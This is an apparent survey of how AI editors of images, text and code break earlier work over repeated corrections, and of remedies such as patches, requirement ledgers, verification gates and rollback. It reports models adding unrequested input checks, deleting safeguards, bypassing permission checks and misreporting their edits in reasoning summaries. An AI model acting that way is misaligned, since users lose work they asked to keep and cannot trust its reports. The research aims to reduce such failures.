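Noise, lost texture and sometimes a greenish tint became obvious after about 5 to 10 steps. One picture showed a grid of faces with four-coloured eyes, and within five steps only red and blue remained in the eyes. The model also cropped nearly every picture at the first step, probably because it can produce only certain sizes. Neither rewording the prompt nor asking the model to remove noise helped. Quality declined in a similar way in a single continuous session, where the model still had access to the clean early pictures.

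The model also got worse at following instructions. When it was told to add one apple to a table at each step, the count stayed at seven for three steps, while the summary of its reasoning gave the count as eight. On the next step, it added a whole row. In another run, it replaced a papaya with a watermelon instead of adding the watermelon.

The collapse came much sooner than on LME-Bench, where Nano Banana Pro had no collapses in ten turns. Copying must preserve every detail, whereas LME-Bench's edits to the whole picture replace much of it. Tang and colleagues also chose pictures with difficult textures, such as moss and rice terraces, and didn't use GPT-4o to decide when the damage was visible.

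They then tested 23 automatic measures that rate a picture's quality without comparing it to the original. A measure passed if it rated steps 5, 10 and 20 as worse than step 1 for all 12 pictures in the copying runs. None of the 21 conventional measures passed. After 20 copies had covered one picture in noise, its score on BRISQUE, a widely used measure where lower is better, improved from 34.1 to −9.8. A system that used such a measure to choose between versions could pick the damaged one.

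Only RALI and VisualQuality-R1, two recent measures based on large vision-language models, passed. MTEdit-Bench uses their average as its quality score. But RALI's ratings fluctuated when the model added objects, so small changes in that score during real editing may not mean much.

Nano Banana Pro was also slow to detect the problem. Its reasoning summaries first mentioned noise or artefacts after an average of 20 to 37 steps, depending on the picture, long after a person would have seen them.

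### Editing the last picture or starting from the original

Since damage builds up with each turn, one alternative is to go back to the original picture and apply all the edits so far in a single request. Each approach puts different things at risk:

| | Edit the last picture | Redo all edits from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched objects | Get a little worse every turn | Go through only one redrawing |
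| Earlier edits | Usually stay, with some wear | May fail this time or look different |
| Unrequested details the user came to like | Can survive | Disappear unless the original had them |
| What the system needs | The latest picture and request | A full list of requests, without those the user withdrew |

In the *EdiVal-Agent* comparison described earlier, Nano Banana was one of the editors that did better with separate edits, while Qwen-Image-Edit did better with one combined request. The comparison stops at three edits, and ten changes would probably be harder to make at once.

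Dorfman and colleagues trained a version of FLUX.2 that received both the original picture and the latest one. Its consistency score rose from 3.85 to 4.08 out of 5, but its instruction-following score fell from 3.38 to 2.80 because it undid earlier edits. A stool that the user had made yellow at turn 3 was blue again by turn 6, and a green ball went back to red. The model received only the current request, so it could easily treat those colours as drift rather than as changes the user had asked for.

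If the librarian started again from version 1 with all three corrections, the image would be redrawn once instead of three times. If each redrawing loses the cello 10% of the time, the cello would survive 90% of the time instead of 73%. But the editor would have to get the date, the column and the wording right together, and a border that first appeared in version 3 would be lost, even if the librarian liked it.

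## Restricting what a correction may change

The main argument for local edits is that a correction can't damage a part of the output it can't reach. In the earlier example of a 12-item brief with a 10% break rate, one correction to a draft that met 11 items had a 28% chance of producing a draft that met all 12. If the correction can reach only three of those 11 items, the chance rises to 66% (0.9 for the correction succeeding, times 0.9^3 for the three items staying intact).

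A local edit leaves the rest of the text, code or image unchanged, but it can still break a requirement. One added sentence can push a notice over its word limit. Similarly, the museum's new input checks reject half-point ratings, even though the line that computes the average is unchanged.

### Patches for code and text

With search-and-replace, the model quotes the passage it wants to change and writes a replacement. Ordinary software then makes the swap and leaves the rest unchanged. The quoted passage has to occur exactly once in the text. In the museum's price list, "Open Tuesday to Sunday, adults" appears under four galleries, so the model would have to quote the gallery's name too. A line-numbered patch instead gives the position of the lines to delete and add.

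Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters to answer in each format. They averaged the share of programs that passed their tests over five sets of editing tasks:

| What the model writes | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 57.1% |
| Line-numbered patch, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| Line-numbered patch with three lines of context | 33.2% |
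| Search-and-replace, shortest unique passage | 45.7% |
| Search-and-replace, at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Search-and-replace of whole functions | 57.3% |

The model was bad at line numbers even when the researchers numbered the code for it. Short fragments were also hard for it to write, which the researchers think is because models learn mostly from complete code. Replacing whole functions solved both problems. When the model could also choose to rewrite the whole program if that was shorter, it matched full rewriting and saved over 30% of the time and cost on long programs.

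A test can fail because the correction didn't work or because it broke an old feature, so these scores don't show how many regressions the patches prevented. Patches that quote text fail more safely than patches that use line numbers. If the quoted passage doesn't match, the software can reject the edit and keep the old version, whereas a wrong line number can put the change in the wrong place. Neither format helps if a model with editing tools rewrites the whole file, as models often did in DELEGATE-52.

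### When the model decides how much to change

A patch protects only the code it leaves unchanged, and models often change more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair, which never touched more than two lines. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that nobody had asked for. Both repairs passed the tests, but new input checks were the most common cause of failure in the eight-turn programming study described earlier.

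Across 50 combinations of model and settings, unnecessary changes amounted to about 20% of a function's length. When the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the excess fell in all 50 combinations, to an average of 13%, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 points. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort improved most, from 30% to 16%. The instruction is worth including, but it doesn't prevent all unnecessary changes. The figures also slightly overstate the problem, because in a blind review of 100 large repairs, about 18% of the clear cases were judged to be valid alternative fixes.

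A model can also specialise in editing. *HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts a general model with 3 billion parameters for this task. For each request, a small extra network reads the instruction and the text and temporarily adjusts the model's weights. Training also puts extra emphasis on the words an edit should change, because the unchanged words are far more numerous and would otherwise outweigh them.

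The researchers tested it on series of edits, each starting from the model's previous output. The score compares the words a model added or substituted with those in a reference edit, and a perfect match scores 1:

| Type of text | HyperEdit | FineEdit-Pro, an earlier editing model | Qwen-3-8B, a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX documents | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.467 | 0.445 | 0.393 |
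| Program code | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.052 |
| Specialised computer languages | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.037 |
| Overall | 0.248 | 0.209 | 0.171 |

HyperEdit led FineEdit-Pro by 18% on these series and by 9% on single edits, although it wasn't trained on series. Nearly all of the lead came from LaTeX, and it trailed FineEdit-Pro on code. The score is a weak measure of regressions. Needless rewording lowers it, but a paragraph that the model silently drops adds no new words and may not affect it. HyperEdit tends to change less, but it still writes out the edited text itself, so nothing restricts what it can change.

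### Masks and layers for images

With a mask, the user or a program marks an area of a picture, and the editor changes only what is inside. The librarian could mark the date and leave the cello outside. The software must paste the original pixels back around the marked area, because encoding and decoding a picture slightly alters all of it, even without an edit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Qwen-Image-Layered* that masks work poorly where one object partly hides another or where edges are soft, because it is unclear which pixels the edit should cover.

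They propose splitting the picture into layers, as designers do in Photoshop. Each layer has a colour and an opacity, α, at every pixel. Software stacks the layers from the bottom up:

result = α × colour of this layer + (1 − α) × colour beneath

Where the date's layer is fully transparent, α is 0 and the colour beneath shows through exactly, so replacing the digits can't affect a cello on another layer. Their model, trained partly on Photoshop files, splits a flat picture into as many as 20 layers. They measured how accurately it separates the layers but showed the benefit for editing only through examples. The guarantee also depends on a clean split, because any part of the cello's neck that ends up in the date's layer can change along with the date.

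A layer that the editor changes in isolation may no longer fit the scene. If a user swaps a vase for a lamp, the table's layer keeps the vase's shadow. Merging the layers, editing the picture and splitting it again gives the editor the full scene, but content then leaks between layers. *LimeCross* (Morita, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the editor the other layers as context but lets it change only one. It removes that context in the last steps so that the editor doesn't copy the other layers' appearance into the new object. When several layers need changing, it works from back to front, since objects in front take their lighting from the background.

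On 1,500 layered scenes, LimeCross kept layers cleaner and made the combined pictures more realistic than other editors. But it still can't change a layer the user hasn't selected. If a user adds a lamp to a room without selecting the table's layer, the lamp can match the room's light but can't cast any light on the table.

### A contract for each revision

A revision contract states what a correction may change and what must stay. For the librarian's first correction, the date may change, while the colours, column, wording and cello must stay. The system can take the list of what must stay from the poster, so the contract can include the cello even though no message mentions it.

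*AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a system that uses such contracts to write social-media posts. The system first decides whether a request is local, such as a new title, or redefines the task, such as a different audience. For a local request, it records what is fixed and what is open, writes one new version and links it to the version it came from. If the request redefines the task, the system returns the user to the planning stage after they confirm, so that it does not preserve requirements that no longer apply.

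Their experiment didn't test the contract. On 48 invented tasks, one group of revisions used only the old post and the request, while the other also used the original task description, brand profile and related material. An LLM judge rated preservation at an average of 4.46 out of 5 without the extra material and 4.75 with it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24 after correction for multiple tests). The checking step that should enforce the fixed items was also switched off. Without such a check, a contract is only an instruction that the model may not follow.

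### Letting the user edit the answer

In the method that Choi and colleagues call in-place feedback, the user edits the faulty passage in the model's last answer and deletes any later text that depends on it, and the model continues from there. Suppose a model prices a school visit to the museum as 24 pupils at £6, or £134, plus £40 for a guide, making £174. The user changes £134 to £144 and deletes the total, and the model then arrives at £184. Nothing before the edit can change, because the model only adds text after it. The wrong figure is also gone from the conversation, so it can't influence the next answer.

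They compared this with ordinary feedback on maths, science, coding and logic problems, using five open models. An agent based on GPT-5-mini stood in for the user and turned the feedback into edits. To find out why the method helped, they also tried sending the edited answer as a new message while keeping the old conversation. The table gives cumulative accuracy after nine rounds:

| Problems and model | First answer | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer sent as a message | In-place feedback |
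|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Hard maths, Gemma-3-4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Graduate science, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Graduate science, Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain on the science questions came from putting the correction in the right place, while all of Qwen's gain on maths came from removing the old conversation. Cumulative scores apparently keep counting a problem as solved once a model has solved it, so they would hide later regressions.

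The solver-checked ZebraLogic puzzles give a clearer picture. The researchers matched one measure to each of their three kinds of failure and followed three small models for ten turns:

| Failure | Measure | Ordinary feedback | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct content becomes wrong | Correct cells that stay correct | Above 90% throughout | Usually higher when the feedback covered every wrong cell |
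| Model ignores the feedback | Flagged cells that become correct | Falls as the conversation grows | Higher in later turns |
| Model makes new errors further on | Unflagged wrong cells that become correct | Falls, eventually below 10% | Higher throughout |

In-place feedback therefore mainly helped models accept corrections and work out their consequences. Ordinary feedback already kept most correct cells, although a break rate just under 10% can still stall progress. When the researchers removed the earlier conversation from ordinary feedback, models lost more correct cells, perhaps because they could no longer copy from several earlier answers.

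These puzzles don't show what a strict lock would achieve, because the agent deleted the final grid each time. The model had to write it again and sometimes overwrote the user's correction. In a check with Gemma-3-4B, only 41% of the agent's edits on the maths problems and 54% on the puzzles were appropriate, so real users might gain more. But most commercial providers don't let users continue from an edited answer, and the tests didn't include any commercial models.

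### Fifteen people compare three ways of correcting

Choi and colleagues ran a user study with 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English. Gemma-3-27B summarised parts of papers that the participants knew well. The participants then refined the summaries with ordinary feedback, by editing in place, and in a mixed mode where they chose a method for each correction. Each person worked on up to three summaries in 90 minutes and used all three modes on every summary, in varying order.

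Participants rated each mode from 1 to 10 on satisfaction with the result, uptake of feedback, preservation of what they already liked, improvement of parts they hadn't mentioned, and fatigue. In-place feedback beat ordinary feedback on all five measures, and the gap was largest for fatigue. The mixed mode scored highest on all five.

Participants' comments explain the pattern. With ordinary feedback, the model changed parts they hadn't asked about and undid edits they had accepted, so they had to reread the whole summary each time. Ordinary feedback still worked better when they knew the direction they wanted but not the words. Editing in place was quick for a wrong word or phrase, but it was tedious for many small deletions and didn't help much when they didn't know the fix. It also sometimes slightly changed the sentences after the edit. In the mixed mode, participants typically restructured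 the summary with ordinary feedback first, then polished details in place.

The ratings come from 15 people who knew which mode they were using, and nobody counted regressions. The complaints about unwanted changes may be compatible with the puzzle results, where over 90% of correct cells survived, because a puzzle cell is either right or wrong, while a reader may dislike the rewording of a sentence that is still accurate.

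### Corrections that have to spread

Some corrections require changes elsewhere in the text or code. If a novelist renames Anna as Clara, search-and-replace will catch every "Anna" but miss "Annie" and the handkerchief embroidered with an A. If the museum's averaging function starts to require a second input, every piece of code that calls it with one input will fail. A locked passage can therefore regress even though its text stays the same, because an edit elsewhere makes it wrong.

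*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measures how well editors update sentences that depend on a changed fact, using 122 edits to synthetic research papers. One edit cuts the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80, so that synthetic paper's descriptions of the dataset as "medium-scale" and "neither tiny nor sprawling" also have to change. On average, each edit affected about 16 other sentences. An editor that changed only the directly targeted sentences updated 4% of the dependent ones.

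Language models easily updated repeated numbers and standard labels. In the hard cases, where a sentence paraphrased the fact, the five systems updated between 15% and 71% of the sentences. The best, a Claude Opus model, fell from 71% to 56% when it had to write a short plan first. One explanation Kruthof offers is that planning makes a model too cautious. In MR DRE, an edit plan nearly halved the amount of content that OpenAI's research agent broke, so plans may suppress necessary changes along with unwanted ones. The test papers were artificial, but 37% of a sample of 199 recent papers on language technology contained a description that depended on a number elsewhere in the paper.

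A system can let a correction change passages beyond its target by tracking which passages depend on one another. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does this for documents. It maps links, such as a paragraph that cites Figure 3 or a proof that relies on an earlier definition. For each edit, it gives the model the target and the passages linked to it. Afterwards, it checks that references still point to something and flags changed terms for review.

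Across six models, the share of edits that left the document consistent rose from 57% to 76%. The comparison systems could see the whole document but changed only the target section, so they could not repair references elsewhere. This may account for much of the difference. The researchers also note that documents have no equivalent of a compiler, which can report some broken links in code.

### When regenerating the whole output works better

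Other requests, such as a friendlier tone for an essay or dusk instead of noon in a picture, can't be confined to one part of the output. Preserving the old version can also hinder the correction when the basic arrangement is wrong.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement via Regeneration*, studied pictures that don't match the prompt. The usual remedy is for a model to write itself an editing instruction and carry it out while preserving the rest. Their method, RvR, draws a new picture from the full prompt and a summary of what the first one contained, without its pixel-level detail. All the refinement methods below started from the same image model, BAGEL:

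| Method | GenEval (objects, counts, colours, positions) | DPGBench (long prompts) | UniGenBench++ (varied prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 0.78 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Best editing method on each test | 0.85 | 85.1 | 69.9 |
| RvR | 0.91 | 87.2 | 77.4 |

One prompt asked for a bed to the right of a frisbee, but a large window filled more than half of the first picture. Two editing methods kept the window, which left too little room to move the bed, while RvR redrew the scene and got the positions right. Preserving more of the first picture also made RvR perform worse. Its DPGBench score fell from 87.2 to 86.4 when the researchers gave it that picture's pixel-level detail.

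These scores measure only how well a picture matches the prompt. If the user had come to like the window, as the librarian liked the cello, RvR's picture would contain a regression that none of the three tests could detect. The only evidence that RvR keeps correct content over repeated rounds is a few example pictures. Its results therefore support regenerating most strongly in early rounds, while the layout is still wrong and the user has approved little. Once most of the picture is right, a restricted edit protects more. Participants in the summary study also settled on regenerating first and making restricted edits later.

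## Recording requirements, checking them and rolling back

A restricted edit can still break a requirement, and a full regeneration puts every requirement at risk. Either way, the system can check the new version before the user sees it and discard it if it breaks a requirement. To do that, the system needs a list of the requirements.

### The procedure

1. Keep a requirement ledger, with a way to check each entry.
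2. Update the ledger from each user message by adding, replacing or withdrawing entries.
3. Produce one or more candidates from the last accepted version.
4. Check each candidate against every active requirement, including the new request.
5. Accept a candidate only if it makes the requested change and breaks nothing.
6. Otherwise, roll back: discard the candidate and try again from the last accepted version. After a few failures, tell the user which requirements are in the way.

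Suppose the librarian's assistant starts a ledger when the librarian reports the wrong date:

| Requirement | Source | Check | Version 1 | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date is 12 June | Brief and correction | Read the date | not met | met | met |
| White on dark green | Brief | Measure the colours | met | met | met |
| Programme in one column | Brief | Inspect the layout | met | **not met** | met |
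| Plain wording | Brief | Search for exclamation marks, then judge the tone | met | met | met |
| Cello drawing | Already in version 1 | Compare with version 1 | met | met | met |

Candidate A is the two-column poster the librarian received in the original story. The assistant now rejects it, returns to version 1 and produces candidate B, which passes every check. The librarian's two later corrections both concerned damage from earlier corrections, so the conversation can end here.

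If the checks are accurate and cover every requirement, the number of requirements met can never fall, and the plateau described earlier disappears. For the draft that meets 11 of 12 requirements, each attempt has a 90% chance of making the last correction. At a 10% break rate, one attempt completes the brief 28% of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts does so 63% of the time. At a 5% break rate, the chances are 51% with one attempt and 88% with three. Real gains would be smaller, because models tend to repeat their mistakes.

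Strict acceptance also needs reliable checks. If each check wrongly fails an intact item 5% of the time, a flawless version has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five checks and a 92% chance of failing at least one of 50. Repeating each failed check, and rejecting the version only if the same check fails again, would cut the 92% to about 12% if the errors were independent. A judge's errors often aren't.

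### Splitting a request into checkable items

Ferraz and colleagues built an early version of this loop in 2024, called DeCRIM (decompose, critique and refine). It first splits a request into separate requirements. For a holiday tweet, the requirements were a 280-character limit, no hashtags, a funny and mean tone about humanity, and a holiday theme. A critic model then checks the answer against each requirement, and the original model rewrites the answer until it passes every check or reaches the limit on rounds.

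They tested DeCRIM with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 302 requests from real users:

| Who lists the requirements | Who checks them | Answers that meet every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no revision) | Nobody | 76.8% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% |
| Mistral | Mistral trained as a judge | 80.5% |
| People | Mistral | 78.5% |
| People | Mistral trained as a judge | 82.4% |
| People | GPT-4-Turbo | 93.7% |

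A better list added two to three points, and training the critic added four to five. As a critic, untrained Mistral sent good answers back for revision and let bad ones through. The last row is an unrealistic upper bound because GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the final grader, so Mistral could keep revising until its grader accepted the answer.

### Adding what the user never said

DeCRIM's list contains only what the user asked for, so it would leave out the cello. To protect unstated requirements, a system has to look at the output itself.

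*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) records a program's security safeguards as "anchors" that later versions must keep. To find them, the system searches the current code for functions whose names suggest that they validate input, code that raises permission errors, and functions that stand between a user's input and a risky operation such as a database query. It rejects any revision that removes a hard anchor, but only gives a warning if a revision removes a soft one.

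*EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to images. For each edit, a planning model lists the regions that must not change, and the system carries these forward along with the user's requests. On the poster, the cello could be one of these regions.

The distinction between hard and soft entries is useful for requirements that a system has inferred. The evidence that the librarian wants the cello is weak, so the assistant shouldn't reject every layout without it. It could treat the cello as a soft entry and tell the librarian if the poster it delivers leaves the cello out.

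### Retiring entries that no longer apply

If the librarian asks for navy instead of green, the system has to remove the old entry, or it will reject every correct version. When EditAgent checks earlier requests, it can mark one as "superseded", but only if a later request deliberately changed the same property. An accidental colour change still counts as a violation.

Software projects have the same problem with tests. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, TEBench, from 314 past changes to ten open-source Java projects. They gave coding agents the changed code with the old tests and asked them to update the tests. They used F1 to score how well the agents found the tests that needed work. F1 falls when an agent misses such tests or changes others.

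| Problem with the test | Equivalent on the poster | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking: it fails because the code has deliberately changed | The librarian wants navy, but the check still looks for green | 60% |
| Stale: it passes but no longer tests the intended behaviour | The concert gains a second night, 13 June, but the check looks only for 12 June | 36% |
| Missing: new behaviour has no test | The librarian adds a ticket price, and nothing checks it | 53% |

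All seven combinations of agent and model, from early 2026, scored between 46% and 49% overall. The agents typically ran the tests, fixed whatever failed and stopped, so they had no reason to look at stale tests that still passed. In one case, developers had changed where an HTML library puts line breaks. One old test removed all line breaks before comparing results, so it kept passing without testing the new behaviour.

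The scores probably understate the agents' ability, because they were graded against the developers' own changes. If an agent sensibly updated a test that the developers had left alone, that counted as an error. Still, the results suggest that a system should compare each new message with every ledger entry, instead of waiting for a check to fail before reviewing the ledger.

Age is a poor reason to drop a user's requirement. In SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, less important anchors expire after five or ten rounds unless the code they protect is still there. That may make sense for code that developers have replaced, but if a user's first message bans exclamation marks, the ban still applies at turn 20.

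### Choosing which checks to rerun

A poster has few requirements, so an assistant can check all of them every time, but a large program may have thousands of tests. Developers commonly record which code each test runs and, after an edit, rerun only the tests that use the changed code. They run the complete suite less often, such as nightly or before a release. They may also run recently failed tests first to reject a bad change sooner.

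Rerunning only selected tests saves time but can miss regressions. As a baseline for TEBench, Shang and colleagues selected every test that directly called a changed function and whose file imported the changed class. This found 74% of the breaking tests and missed the rest, probably because many of them reached the changed code through other functions. Only about 2% of the selected tests needed an update. That is a poor result for an agent deciding which tests to rewrite, but it matters less for rerunning tests, where an unnecessary run only takes extra time.

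A ledger could record the same kind of link between each requirement and the parts of the output it depends on. If software replaces the date on a poster and copies everything else, the assistant doesn't need to check the cello again. A word limit depends on every sentence, so the assistant has to check it after any edit. After a full regeneration, it has to check every requirement. Skipping unaffected checks helps most when a model judges the output, because each verdict costs money and could be a false alarm.

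### Rerunning the tests after every turn

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models in their eight-turn programming study. Snowball Recap adds a one-line reminder of each earlier change to every new request. Verification Gate runs the original tests after every turn. If the pass rate has dropped, the model gets one more attempt, with the number of failed tests, the last passing program and the current request.

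| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3, tests passed, turn 1 → 8 | DeepSeek-V3, tasks with a regression | Llama-3.1-8B, tests passed, turn 1 → 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% → 75.8% | 43.2% | 76.1% → 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Snowball Recap | 91.2% → 80.1% | 36.7% | 76.1% → 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Verification Gate | 91.1% → 87.9% | 12.5% | 76.1% → 47.3% | 54.8% |
| Both | 90.5% → 87.0% | 13.8% | 76.1% → 42.3% | 59.4% |

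DeepSeek-V3 started three to four points higher in the runs with remedies, although the remedies begin only at turn two. Ma and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's online service. It is therefore fairer to compare how far each run fell. DeepSeek-V3 lost 11.8 points without a remedy, 11.1 with the recap and 3.2 with the gate, so most of the recap's apparent gain was already there at turn one. Llama started at the same level every time, and it lost 44.5 points without a remedy, 40.3 with the recap and 28.8 with the gate. Using both remedies was slightly worse than using the gate alone.

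In the researchers' example for turn four, the recap covers only turns two and three. It doesn't restate the original task, which is what the tests measure, and that may be part of why it helped so little.

An advantage of the gate is that the model restarts from a working program, whereas the BOBA agents that received only a "verification failed" message had to repair their own broken code.

However, the tests that triggered the gate also produced the final score, and the gate kept a retry only if it passed at least as many tests as the first attempt, so a retry could never lower that turn's score. The tests also cover only the first turn's request, so a model that was asked to add caching and returned the old program unchanged would have passed the gate and scored well.

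Developers rerun a project's own tests, so the method is reasonable. But the 87.9% doesn't measure how much untested behaviour survived, or how many new requests the model carried out. A stronger experiment would use half of the tests for the gate and keep the other half for scoring.

The gate is also more lenient than the numbered procedure above, because it keeps a rejected program that broke something if the retry does worse. How often this happened is unknown, but it may help explain why Llama still lost so much despite triggering the gate 2.3 times per task on average.

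### Checks that cover only part of the problem

In the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS experiments, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-Nano revise short programs ten times each, with requests such as adding a feature or improving speed. One gate rejected any revision that introduced a new finding in static analysis, which scans code for known patterns of vulnerability without running it. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 compared the first and last versions for hidden degradation, meaning weakened safeguards that the scanner may not detect. Because Claude Opus 4.5 took no part in the gate, this evaluation is more independent than that of Verification Gate.

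| Protection | Programs with more serious vulnerabilities, according to the scanner | Programs with hidden degradation, according to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Static analysis must find nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and static analysis | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

In one revision, the user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted the function that checked user input before it reached a database. The scanner missed this because the database queries still followed a safe pattern. In another case, the user asked for better performance, and the model replaced specific error handling with code that silently ignored every error. In a third, a shortcut for administrators bypassed the permission checks.

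The increase from 12.5% to 20.8% could be chance, since it means only 20 programs instead of 12 out of 96. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a passed scan as proof of safety and then attempt larger changes, but their figures don't support this. The model added and deleted about 71,300 lines in total with static analysis and 72,000 without it. It's safer to conclude that static analysis eliminated the problems it could detect without reducing the hidden ones.

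A scanner that detects only some flaws can reduce the number of bad revisions and still mislead developers. Suppose that out of 100 revisions, 80 are sound, 10 contain a flaw that the scanner detects and 10 have lost a safeguard without the scanner detecting the loss. If the gate replaces each rejected revision until all 100 pass, about 11 of the accepted ones will lack a safeguard. The number of bad revisions has fallen from 20 to about 11, but the scanner detects none of them, so a developer who trusts it may skip the manual review that would have found them.

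The full system accepts a revision only if the tests pass, the scanner finds nothing new, the change stays within a size limit and the anchors are intact. After a rejection, it tries again and eventually rolls back. Hidden degradation fell to 2 of 96 programs, and the difference from the unprotected runs is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers didn't report hidden degradation when they removed parts of the system, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the anchors.

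Rejecting revisions also means that some requests go unfulfilled. The full system completed 77% of tasks, compared with 100% when nothing could be rejected. Passing on lessons from earlier rejections raised the success rate of retries from 23% to 53%. Any evaluation of a gate should therefore report the fix rate too.

### Checks that are wrong

An incorrect ledger entry can do more harm than a missing one. *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to call software tools, for example to book a hotel. Before the program runs, a model writes a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation, grades the program against it and revises the program for up to five rounds.

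The checklist can catch errors that wouldn't cause a crash. In one example, a user wanted a hotel without a pool, and the program passed "-pool" to the booking tool as if it were a preference. The checklist flagged the call, and the revised program filtered the results instead.

Across seven models, the average success rate was 62% with no revision, 64% with free-form self-criticism, 78% with a general checklist and 86% with a checklist written for each task. The researchers then damaged the documentation and repeated the test with GPT-4o:

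| Documentation | No revision | RubricRefine |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| Last 75% of each description removed | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| Names of the tools' inputs replaced with wrong ones | 60.0% | 42.1% |

The checks still helped when the documentation was incomplete, but they made results worse when it was wrong. The model copied the wrong names into its checklist and then rewrote correct calls to match, so the checking itself caused regressions. Even with correct documentation, checklists written for each task sometimes hurt results on simpler tasks that needed a single call, because they included requirements that the task didn't have.

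The same could happen to the librarian. If the assistant misreads the correction and records the date as 12 July, the procedure will reject every poster with the right date and accept those with the wrong one. LeVine and colleagues propose comparing the documentation with the actual tools first, though they didn't test this. The equivalent for a ledger is to show the user new or changed entries, which is quick when there are one or two per turn.

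A solver like the one in Kawada's puzzles wouldn't detect the wrong date, because it is perfectly consistent with the rest of the ledger.

### Checking earlier edits in images

Images are harder to check because programs can test few of the requirements. After each turn from the second onward, EditAgent gives a vision-language model the original picture, up to five earlier results and the current picture, with close-ups of the places that earlier requests changed. The model checks whether each request still holds. In one example, a user asked for frosted glass in a window and then for more daylight, and the second edit made the glass clear again. The check detected this, and EditAgent frosted the glass again while keeping the room bright.

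EditAgent makes at most one such repair per turn, and only if the model is reasonably confident that something broke. It keeps the repair only if a judge accepts the result. This limits the damage from a false alarm, which would otherwise make the model redraw a correct picture again.

Xu and colleagues also give the judge a verification record with each candidate picture. The record contains a map of the pixels that changed, a close-up of the requested region, and measurements that suit the edit, such as brightness or sharpness. It separates what a program has already confirmed from what the judge must decide by eye.

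They tested the records on 515 sets of candidate edits in which professional photo retouchers had marked the usable ones. A random pick would have been usable 59% of the time. Their main judge chose a usable edit 73.6% of the time when it compared the candidates without records, and 81.3% with them. Six other judges also improved, by 6 to 9 points. The records helped most with subtle changes such as sharpening or removing noise, where they raised the main judge's accuracy from 36.8% to 80.3%.

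### Starting each attempt from the source

When an image edit fails, a system can try to fix the failed picture or start again from the picture before it. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 144 editing requests, with up to four generated images each. In sequential refinement, the system edited its latest output in response to a model's feedback. In parallel search, the system made two attempts from the source picture. If the judge accepted neither, the system revised the prompt and made two more from the same source.

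Five professional photo editors, who didn't know which method had produced each picture, preferred the parallel result in 102 cases and the sequential one in 28, with 14 ties. Parallel search also needed at most two calls to the judge, compared with four for sequential search. This supports discarding a failed picture instead of repairing it.

Each of those requests was complete from the start, and a model gave the feedback. In a conversation with several corrections, EditAgent starts every retry from the source of the current step, which already contains the earlier edits. It also keeps every accepted version in a branching history, so the user can return to any of them.

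On the three-edit test from *EdiVal-Agent*, the full system raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's overall score after the third edit from 47.6 to 55.5. A basic agent with planning, retries and the check of earlier requests reached 49.4. Adding specialised tools, such as one for removing objects, raised the score to 52.4. Comparing parallel candidates then raised it to 53.2, and adding verification records raised it to 55.5. Nobody tested the system with only the check of earlier requests removed, so that check's contribution is unknown. The process takes roughly ten times as long as using the editor alone, which a librarian might accept for a final poster but probably not for every small change.

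## Training models to preserve what is already right

Checking and retrying don't change the model, so it keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Training could lower the break rate itself.

Ordinary training does little to reduce regressions. Developers usually train image editors on single edits of clean pictures, which causes the exposure bias described earlier. For code, *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that leading AI labs commonly use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well, and base the score only on unit tests. A one-line repair and a rewrite of the whole function get the same score if both pass.

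Some developers train models to recognize when they shouldn't make an edit. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) lists 65,914 training examples, and in 13,749 of them the right response is no edit, for instance because the programmer's intention is unclear. These examples teach a model when to leave code alone, but not how to change one part and keep the rest.

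### A reward with a penalty for breaks

A simple remedy is to subtract breaks from fixes:

reward = fix rate − λ × break rate

Here λ (lambda) sets how much breaks cost. Suppose a draft meets nine requirements and the user asks for one correction. The model can return the draft unchanged, make a local edit, or rewrite everything:

| Response | Fix rate | Break rate | Reward, λ = 0.2 | Reward, λ = 2 | Reward, λ = 20 |
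|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Local edit | 80% | 5% | 0.79 | **0.70** | −0.20 |
| Full rewrite | 95% | 30% | **0.89** | 0.35 | −5.05 |

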